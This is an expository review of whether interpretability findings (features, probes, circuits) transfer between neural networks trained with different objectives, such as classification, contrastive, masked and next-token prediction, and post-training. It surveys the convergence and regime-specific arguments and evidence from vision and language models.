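# Do interpretability findings transfer between models trained with different objectives?

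## Training objectives, interpretability findings and what transfer means

Interpretability research tries to explain which properties of its input a trained neural network represents, and through what steps it turns them into an output. Most results come from studying a single model. For instance, researchers find units in an image classifier that respond to curved edges, or a pattern of activity in a language model that separates true statements from false ones. Such a finding is established only for that model, and much of its value depends on whether it also holds in other models.

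One reason interpretability findings might not transfer between models is that the models were trained differently. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of mechanistic work, which looks for a network's internal algorithms, has studied three model families: convolutional image networks, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. The first typically learned to label photographs, the second to restore hidden words and the third to predict the next word. Chat assistants have gone through several further stages of training, with their own objectives.

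### Training objectives

A training objective is the quantity a model is trained to optimise. Developers usually express it as a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is bad, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower it. The training regime is the objective together with the training data and procedure.

In supervised classification, every training example has a label. For a photograph labelled "beagle", training rewards the model only for assigning a high probability to "beagle", whatever else the picture shows.

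Contrastive learning trains a model on pairs, such as photographs and their captions. The model turns each photograph and each caption into a vector, and training rewards it for placing a photograph of a beagle closer to its own caption, "a beagle asleep on a sofa", than to the other captions in the batch. Some contrastive models use no text and instead learn to place two crops of the same photograph close together and crops of different photographs far apart.

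Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the model to restore it. If the verb in "the beagle slept on the sofa" is hidden, the model should assign a high probability to "slept", and it can use the words on both sides. Vision models can learn the same way from images with missing patches. Masked diffusion language models use a related, more recent method. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes training in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is hidden with a probability *t* that varies between 0 and 1, so the model trains on everything from intact text to fully masked sequences. To generate text, the model starts with masks and fills them in over several steps.

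Next-token prediction allows only the text to the left. Given "the beagle slept on the", training rewards a high probability on whatever token actually came next. For a sequence of *n* tokens the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Next-token training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example conversations, training the model to give a high probability to each token of the assistant's replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, labelled with the one a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human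 feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate reward model to these preferences, then rewards the language model for replies that score well. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that do not depend on human preferences, such as one point for a mathematics solution with the correct final number and zero otherwise.

### Features, probes and circuits

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. This list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and much of interpretability consists of finding meaningful directions in that space. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to that sum.

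Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the field much of this vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually treated as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. Single units often make poor features. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied closely, has one unit that responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to untangle such mixtures. An SAE is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation *x* as

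$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where *b* is a constant, each *d*<sub>i</sub> is a direction, and only a few of the many thousand strengths *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) differ from zero on any one input. (A crosscoder is a dictionary of this kind trained on two models at once.)

Probing starts with a property the researcher has already chosen. The researcher labels a set of inputs, for example as true or false statements, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the model's activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights give a direction in activation space for the property.

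A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers choose a task, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, and interfere with nodes and edges to learn which ones the task depends on. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the whole model does on that task.

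As Sharkey and colleagues explain, a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so a good probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. A causal test checks for use by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on behaviour. Researchers may remove a component's contribution (ablation), copy an activation from one input's run into another's (patching), or add a direction to the residual stream (steering). For example, a transformer layer moves information between positions through units called heads. If removing one head destroys an ability and removing its neighbours does not, that head contributes to the ability. However, measured faithfulness can depend on exactly how the experimenter carries out the intervention.

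### Four measures

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a probe's performance as the probability that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on ranking, a probe can keep a high AUC on a new model even when its old decision threshold no longer works.

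Unexplained variance measures the error in a reconstruction of activations, such as an SAE's. It is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the total squared deviation of the activations from their mean. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always predicting the mean.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole representations. Let *X* and *Y* hold two models' activations on the same inputs, one row per input, with each column's mean subtracted. The linear version is

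$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. It reaches 1 when one representation is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. A high value does not identify which features the models have in common, and a few directions with large variance can dominate it.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares circuits by the Jaccard overlap of their edges, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, where *A* and *B* are the two circuits' edge sets. Two circuits of 100 edges each that have 80 in common score 80/120, or about 0.67, even though each shares 80% of its edges with the other.

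The overlap between two models' circuits depends on how many edges count as the circuit. For a base Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version, *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports 0.67 for the top 10 edges and 0.35 for the top 1,000. Overlap also has to be compared with chance. In one comparison in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), the observed overlap was 0.137, while random sets of the same sizes gave 0.139. Even within one model, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits extracted from different variants of one task, so an overlap of 0.5 between two models is weak evidence that they differ. For models trained from separate random initializations, overlap means little unless their heads are matched first, because the numbering of heads within a layer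 is arbitrary.

### Where the question came from

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that perform equally well have also learned the same things. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying only the random starting weights. The classifiers' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Some pairs correlated at nearly 1, others at only about 0.3. The researchers concluded that networks share a core of features, while rarer features appear in some networks but not others.

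Five years later, Olah and colleagues stated the optimistic reading as a general claim, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal and the claim speculative, and warned that a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector could correlate strongly and still be different features. All the networks they named were image classifiers, so the architecture varied and, to some extent, so did the data, but the training objective hardly did. Later work extended the idea, notably the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts more convergence as models grow. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed whether conclusions transfer between model families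 as an open question.

### Four meanings of transfer

"The finding transfers" can report any of four results, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the weakest sense of transfer, the same method works on a second model. A researcher trains a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) or probe on that model, or repeats the circuit search, and gets usable results. Those results may still disagree completely with the ones from the first model.

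Unchanged transfer is stricter, because the researcher applies the existing tool directly to the other model's activations without refitting it. This requires the two models to have activation vectors of equal length and nearly the same coordinate system. A base model and its post-trained descendants may meet both conditions, but two independently trained models generally do not.

Mapped transfer relaxes this requirement. The researcher runs both models on the same inputs, learns a map from one activation space to the other, and applies the tool through the map. Success shows that the activations contain the information in a form the map can recover, though a flexible enough map may compute some of that information itself.

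Finally, a conclusion about mechanism may transfer, meaning that the second model produces the behaviour by the same steps as the first. Only causal tests in the second model can establish this, because a probe may transfer perfectly between two models even when only one of them uses the property it detects.

In one small experiment, interpretability methods transferred between training objectives, but the circuit known from next-token models did not transfer intact. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied induction, the ability to notice that a passage repeats and to copy the token that belongs there. In next-token models, the known circuit has two stages: one head records which token came just before each position, and a later head uses that record to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. Catruna and Radoi trained small next-token and masked diffusion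 transformers on the same text and applied the standard tools (ablation, decomposition of attention weights, linear probes) to the masked ones. They found a two-sided circuit, in which a second early head records the token just *after* each position. In the two-layer models, ablating that head alone removed roughly half of the benefit the model drew from repetition. A next-token model cannot contain such a head because it has no access to later tokens. The one-sided mechanism therefore does not correctly describe the masked models, although both kinds of model find the repeat and copy the answer.

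Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how finely one describes it, and this can be disputed even when the training objective is the same. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and reported two algorithms. Both place numbers on a circle. The "Clock" adds the two angles, while the "Pizza" averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the average falls in. For a network of the second type, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) replied that both are versions of one more abstract procedure. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues,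 2025) re-analysed the original trained networks, taking units in groups instead of singly, and found the same disc-shaped geometry in the supposed Clock as in the Pizza, so the two no longer look like a clear counter-example to universality.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five senses in which two circuits might be the same: they do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. Two circuits can match in some of these senses but not others. Trott followed heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with nine random seeds for each size. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in almost all of the models, but their position varied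 much more. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and data, and does not list the training objective separately.

### Isolating the objective

That omission matters less for most published comparisons, which could not have isolated the effect of the objective anyway, because models that differ in objective usually differ in much else. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier comparisons between masked and next-token language models, which also differed in size, architecture, training recipe and data. If a feature appears in one such model and not in the other, the objective is only one possible cause. Chance is another, as the unmatched units of Li and colleagues show, so a comparison across objectives needs a baseline from two runs with the same objective.

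Training matched models from scratch is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of the objective. Weller and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with masking and one with next-token prediction, on the same data in the same order. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with 236 saved checkpoints each. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) also compares the two objectives at equal architecture and size. Even in the pairs from Weller and colleagues, as in the experiment by Catruna and Radoi, the attention pattern changes with the objective, because masked models attend in both directions and next-token models attend only backwards. The amount of feedback also differs, because a masked model that hides 30% of its tokens is scored only on those. Converting a finished model to the other objective is no substitute for matched training. When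 Weller and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter next-token model with masking for 50 billion further tokens, it still did worse on a standard language-inference test than a 400-million-parameter model trained with masking throughout.

The natural way to study post-training is to compare a base model with its successive checkpoints after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. This keeps the architecture and starting point fixed, and *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) also measures variation between repeated runs as a baseline. But each stage normally introduces new data along with its new objective. Shared ancestry also makes similarities harder to interpret. A feature found in both a base model and its assistant may simply have survived post-training, so its presence in both is not evidence that each objective would have produced it independently.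 A better-controlled design trains two models from the same base on identical data, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning; *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study by Shi and colleagues that does this. However, reinforcement learning usually trains on replies generated by the model itself, in which case "identical data" means little more than identical prompts.

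## Three answers and the reasoning behind them

Few comparisons isolate the training objective, so expectations about transfer still rest largely on general arguments about how training affects a network. Some researchers argue that capable models converge on much the same representations whatever their objective, so most findings should transfer. Others argue that a network's internals depend on how it was trained, and that two models can behave alike while working differently inside. A third group separates each finding into parts, such as which concepts a model represents and in which layers, and expects only some of the parts to transfer.

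### Findings carry over

The best-known case for convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph of a beagle on a sofa and a sentence describing the scene both record the same event. A model that predicts either photographs or sentences well has to capture regularities in the events they record, and those regularities are the same for both. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

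The hypothesis is about how a model relates inputs to each other, not about its individual units. Huh and colleagues describe a representation *f* by its kernel, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$, which measures how similar the model's activations are for each pair of inputs. Two models can have the same kernel even if their activation vectors differ in length and none of their units match.

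Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence, one of which is the number of tasks a model has to solve. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer work for a thousand tasks than for ten. On this argument, the differences between modern objectives matter less than they seem to, because next-token prediction, contrastive learning and masked prediction each involve many tasks. Sorting photographs into a fixed list of labels constrains a model much less.

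Capacity is another reason to expect models to converge. If a best representation exists, a large model is more likely to reach it, while small models fall short in different ways. Across objectives, this argument holds only if the objectives have similar optimal solutions, as Huh and colleagues state. The dispute is almost entirely about whether real objectives meet that condition.

The last reason is simplicity. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits to their data, and that this bias grows stronger with size. Without it, very large networks could fit their data in many needlessly complicated ways, which would make them less alike.

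For one family of objectives, they show mathematically that the optimal solutions coincide. They imagine a world of discrete events in which every modality records each event without losing information. A contrastive learner that separates observations occurring close together from random pairs then arrives at

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together and *c* is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often they do so than chance would predict. That quantity depends on the events and not on whether the model sees pixels or words, so an image learner and a text learner end up with the same kernel, apart from the constant. The derivation does not cover masked or next-token prediction, and real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains.

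Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. The models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. To measure similarity, they found each input's nearest neighbours in two models and averaged the share of neighbours that the models had in common. Between vision and language models, this share rose with the language model's ability but reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per input, that is an average of 1.6 neighbours in common, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance for a single pair of layers and 1,024 inputs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or large remaining differences.

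The training objective did affect these scores. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, aligned better with language models than the other vision models did. Fine-tuning it to classify photographs reduced that alignment. This fits the argument about the number of tasks, since classification is the narrower objective. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems may not converge at all.

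Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated activations when they have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, and more so for deep models. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between the two models, recomputed the score each time to estimate the chance level, and counted only the similarity above it.

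Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore have representations that increasingly share the same neighbours, but there is little evidence that they share distances or overall layout. The researchers present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

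The refinement matters a good deal for interpretability because most interpretability tools rely on directions. A linear probe for truth works only if true statements about every subject lie on one side of a single plane. Two models could give almost every statement the same nearest neighbours, mostly other statements on the same subject, even if only one of them has such a plane. Transfer through a learned linear map may still succeed when CKA is low, because the map can stretch some directions more than others.

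A separate argument supports transfer from a base model to its post-trained version. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which style and format to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 selected examples, and human judges rated its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. If so little data can produce an assistant, the reasoning goes, the mechanisms researchers find in the base model should still operate in the assistant.

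"Knowledge" and "format" are loose terms, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target when it can call on the model. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of weight changes, so the measure puts three earlier arguments for the hypothesis on one scale. The true minimum is uncomputable, but any working program gives an upper bound. On a test of school mathematics, the base models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B,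 to 72.2%.

Critics object that models do not learn reasoning the way they learn style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a handful of examples was enough to set a model's style, but its accuracy in mathematics kept improving as they added more. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a small amount of information can be enough for good performance even if the best performance requires far more. In their own results for one 3-billion-parameter base model, mathematics scores levelled off only at programs of about 6 gigabytes.

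Even a very short program would show only that there is a simple way to produce the behaviour. Actual post-training adjusts billions of parameters and may produce it differently. Causal tests give more direct evidence. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examines how post-training makes models rely more on a supplied text and less on memorised facts. Steering with a direction found in the model before this training made that model rely more on the text, and could also suppress the gains that supervised fine-tuning and DPO had produced. This is good evidence that post-training reuses existing machinery, though only for one behaviour.

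### Findings belong to the regime that produced them

The opposing argument starts from the mathematical fact that a network's behaviour does not determine its internals. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for a network with two linear layers, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, whose hidden representation is $h = W_1 x$. If $W_1$ is replaced with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, where *Q* is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel and every output stays the same, but the hidden representation becomes $Qh$. If *Q* stretches some directions more than others, the similarities between the hidden representations of different inputs also change. For a network that classifies items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden representations in the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

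Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden representations and compute different functions, because their readouts, which turn representations into answers, can differ. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that measures of how activations vary together cannot establish what a representation is about. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and, in poor light, to foxes. Its correlations with the input do not show whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog or fox" and is always right.

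A defender of convergence can answer that training does not pick among the possible solutions at random. Braun and colleagues' own results support part of this answer. They found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights forces similarities in the hidden representation that reflect the task, while requiring robustness to input noise or good performance on new data leaves the representation largely unconstrained. They saw the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks. If ordinary training favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights, independently trained networks should resemble each other.

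However, this answer makes convergence depend on the training procedure. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a model built from deep linear networks in which representations can converge perfectly, but most of the lowest-loss solutions lack this property. Low loss alone therefore cannot explain the convergence. Something else must select among equally good solutions, and a different training regime might select different ones. Similar outputs also do not guarantee similar internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) finds that the relationship depends on how one measures each kind of similarity, although wider networks in its synthetic experiments tended to have more similar representations.

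*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce pictures of a skull that look the same. The first was evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Behind each image was a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. For the second, the researchers took the same architecture, in a layered form, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Left–right symmetry appears in early layers of the evolved network but only at the output of the trained one. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close an eye, whereas in the trained network it distorts the skull. The difference persisted when the researchers looked at combinations of units and made changes in random directions,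 so it was not just an effect of examining units one by one.

The comparison changes the whole search process, including human selection, as well as the objective. Drawing one image is also a narrow task, and Huh and colleagues would not expect convergence there. Kumar and colleagues answer that the image stands for a network's entire behaviour, since each pixel is a separate input, but they extend the argument to language models mainly by analogy. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly totalled pencils, pens and erasers but failed all three times to total the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that the model used separate mechanisms for the same kind of sum, but it could also have had a single mechanism that sometimes received the wrong numbers.

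*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studies larger language models. Usama and Chang ran 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The main comparisons use 14 of the models, which form 91 pairs. For each model, they found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct, and treated this as the point of decision. Mean CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seemed to encode problems similarly and then work towards answers differently.

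The paper also tested whether the models used the information they shared. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another's with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from a model's activations changed 1.5% of answers, but this test had only five problems because it required ones that all 14 models had solved. On a larger set, removing the directions changed 5.5% of answers.

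These results are suggestive, but several things weaken them. Untrained networks had a mean CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so the 0.875 may reflect architecture more than learning. Another analysis in the same work gives 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point and suggests that the drop depends on how the layers are divided. The transferred probe beat simple guessing by only about three percentage points. Correctness is also an unusual property to test, because a model could represent a problem's difficulty without using that information to choose its answer. Finally, all 16 models are next-token transformers with some post-training, so their differences show that models can diverge under broadly the same objective, but not what a change of objective would add.

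### It depends on what is carried

Usama and Chang expect that findings about how models process their input will generalise, and that findings about reasoning circuits in late layers mostly will not. This is close to the third position, which holds that a single interpretability finding contains several claims, each of which could be true of a second model without the others. For example, "The model detects false statements in layer 15 and uses this to refuse" is a claim about what the model represents, where it does so and what it does with the result.

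Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, separated such claims in two models that write computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using two programming languages, Python and Rust. For each construct in a language, such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that used it properly and others in which the word appeared only in a string, a comment or a variable name. If *A* is the set of neurons active throughout the proper uses and *B* the corresponding set for the bare word, the fraction $|A \setminus B| / |A|$ measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the concept. (These "circuits" are sets of neurons, without the tested connections that the word usually implies.)

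Largely the same constructs had the most specific circuitry in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.638 across 58 Python constructs and 0.673 across 57 Rust constructs. But the concept-specific signal peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both languages. The circuits for six Python keywords, including `import` and `break`, were also organised differently. Qwen's had an early spike in size, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew smoothly. Wilam considers a list of concepts from one model a useful starting point for another, but says that anyone using a probe or intervention at a fixed layer has to find the right layer again.

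The study compares only two models, so it cannot isolate which differences in training or architecture moved the circuitry. Both models learned by next-token prediction, so the study does not test a change of objective. Their rankings agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.65, which leaves more than half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other. The causal evidence comes only from Qwen on Python. Removing the concept-specific neurons had a clear and specific effect for four constructs and a marginal effect for two. For `break`, the effect was no larger than that of removing the same number of random neurons.

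Trott suggests that the mechanisms most likely to recur across models are those that operate directly on the model's units of input and help with its training objective, as induction does in next-token models. By the same reasoning, a new objective should alter the mechanisms most closely tied to the old one. The two-sided induction circuit that Catruna and Radoi found in masked models fits this expectation, since it performs the same function as induction in next-token models but uses a different circuit structure.

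The weakness of this position is that it can explain almost any mix of successes and failures after the fact. To make it testable, its proponents have to state in advance which parts will transfer. Wilam, for example, predicts that if a third code model's concept-specific signal peaks early, its circuits should also grow smoothly and share more neurons between languages.

### Where the predictions differ

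Vision models offer the broadest test because researchers have trained them using labels, captions and the task of filling in missing patches. If findings transfer, capable models should share most features whatever their objective. If findings are specific to the training objective, features should cluster by objective even among equally capable models. Models may also have the same features at different depths in the network, which only the third position specifically predicts.

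Convergence of kernels would not guarantee that masked and next-token language models develop the same circuits, since the Platonic hypothesis does not cover individual heads. The sharpest disagreement is over behaviours that both kinds of model perform equally well. Under the regime-based argument, the mechanisms behind these behaviours could be entirely different, while under the third position they should do a recognisable job through different connections.

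Post-training may create new features or put existing ones to new uses. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts mostly reuse. Feature drift, the gradual shift of a feature's direction during training, complicates this distinction because a drifted feature is neither new nor unchanged. A similar question applies to circuits. If post-training is superficial, circuits should survive supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning alike, but if they depend strongly on the training regime, their survival should vary with the method.

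Applying a probe unchanged from a base model to the assistant trained from it tests only whether a property keeps its direction. If the assistant reuses the base model's feature, the probe will probably work, but it may not. Between unrelated models, researchers have to learn a map from one model's representations to the other's, and they have tried this across 110 model pairs. If the models share global geometry, a simple map would be enough for most properties. If they share only local neighbourhoods, success should vary from one property to another.

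In practice, the three positions differ on how much an auditor can learn about a frontier model by studying a proxy model instead. If models converge strongly despite different training objectives, the auditor could apply many findings from the proxy to the frontier model, but would have to start again if the findings depend strongly on the training regime. On the third position, the auditor can use the proxy to decide which features to look for, but still has to find them in the frontier model and test whether they affect its behaviour.

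## Do supervised, contrastive and masked vision models learn the same features?

Vision offers the broadest test of whether models trained with different objectives learn the same features, and the evidence so far is mixed. Models trained in very different ways share features for familiar kinds of object. But contrastive and masked models differ in how their attention works and in which layers hold information about an object's class, and some features appear in only one model. Fine-tuning on labels makes contrastive and masked models more similar, but some differences remain.

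### Which features recur across models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 162 models. They include convolutional networks and transformers, trained with labels, with captions or by self-supervision, where the training target comes from the image itself. The researchers ran each model on the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer.

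To make the models comparable, Mahner and colleagues first computed each one's kernel, the table of similarities between its activations for every pair of images:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation vector for image *i*, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

They then approximated each table as $S \approx WW^\top$, where *W* has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a "dimension" that lists how strongly each image shows some property. One column might have high values for animals and values near zero for everything else. Because the entries cannot be negative, dimensions cannot cancel each other, which tends to make them recognisable to people.

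The last step matched each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model, using the pairing with the highest total agreement. The agreement between two dimensions is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if their values across all images are proportional. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its partners in all the other models, corrected for the agreement that remains after shuffling the images. A score of 1 would mean that the dimension recurs perfectly in every other model, and 0 that it recurs no more than expected by chance.

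The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Even repeated decompositions of a single model have a median agreement of only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of the practical ceiling. Its average of 0.54 could reflect moderate agreement with all the other models, or near-perfect agreement with about half of them and very little with the rest. A feature specific to one family of objectives would produce the second pattern.

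The shared dimensions were much easier to interpret. Human raters looked at the 64 images that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the images had a concept in common, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% involved a concept, such as animals or food.

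The unshared dimensions matter as much to each model's similarity structure as the shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reconstructed the similarity table. The increase in error was almost unrelated to the dimension's universality (the median correlation within a model was 0.08). The features that are easiest to name are also the most likely to recur, so a catalogue of them would leave out much of what any one model represents. Some of the unshared dimensions may still be artefacts, because this kind of decomposition cannot separate features that a network stores on top of one another.

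### Does the objective affect how much models share?

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor, whether architecture, objective or training data, accounts for universality. Their controlled comparisons only weakly support this conclusion for the objective.

The clearest of these comparisons uses Taskonomy, a set of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. Excluding two tasks that did not belong to a larger group, task type explained an estimated 60% of the variation in universality (ω² = 0.60). Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the network trained to remove noise from images had the least. All the scores were low, with group averages of 0.05 to 0.12 against a median of 0.22 for the full set, probably because each task is narrow. The result shows that the objective can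 matter when everything else is fixed, but not how much it matters between broad objectives such as contrastive learning and masked prediction.

Another comparison involves ten self-supervised networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Some used contrastive learning or a close relative of it, while others used older tasks such as predicting how far a photograph had been rotated. The contrastive group scored 1.76 standard deviations higher (Hedges' *g*), a very large difference, but the *p*-value was 0.065 after correction for multiple tests. The published *p*-values imply a correction for five tests, so the uncorrected value would be about 0.013. With only ten models, narrowly missing the significance threshold is poor evidence that the objective has no effect.

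Mahner and colleagues also compared nine transformers trained on the same image collection to match crops of an image, match images with captions, or do both. The caption-only models scored lowest, but this difference was not significant either. Neither of these self-supervised comparisons includes a masked model.

Older behavioural evidence suggests that contrastive and supervised networks can be similar. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2020) tested eight contrastive and 24 supervised convolutional networks. Networks from different groups made errors on the same images about as consistently as networks from the same group. When shown a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, most networks in both groups classified it by texture.

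The partial exception was SimCLR, a contrastive method whose networks were less biased towards texture than other contrastive networks and much more robust to some kinds of image noise. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether this came from its objective or its augmentations (random crops, colour changes and blurring of the training images). The same doubt applies to most comparisons with masked models, because they do not need such augmentations. Shared errors are also evidence only of similar behaviour, and the models' internal features could still differ.

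### Similarity depends on the images

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measures something different from what Mahner and colleagues measured, although its title seems to contradict their findings. It compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, which range from everyday objects to flowers, aircraft, textures and medical scans. For each dataset, the researchers computed the CKA between every two models, which gives 2,016 similarity values. They then correlated the values from one dataset with those from another. A high correlation means that models which are relatively alike on one dataset are also relatively alike on the other.

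The similarities between models on one dataset correlated with their similarities on another, with a mean correlation of 0.756 over all pairs of datasets and a standard deviation of 0.124. The correlation depended more on the models' training objective than on their architecture or size. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, and similarities between caption-trained and label-trained models were the least consistent.

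The caption-trained models resembled one another most strongly, but the self-supervised models had the more consistent pattern of similarities. Both studies could be right, because the objective may have little effect on how many common object categories a model represents but still affect whether a similarity score holds for new images.

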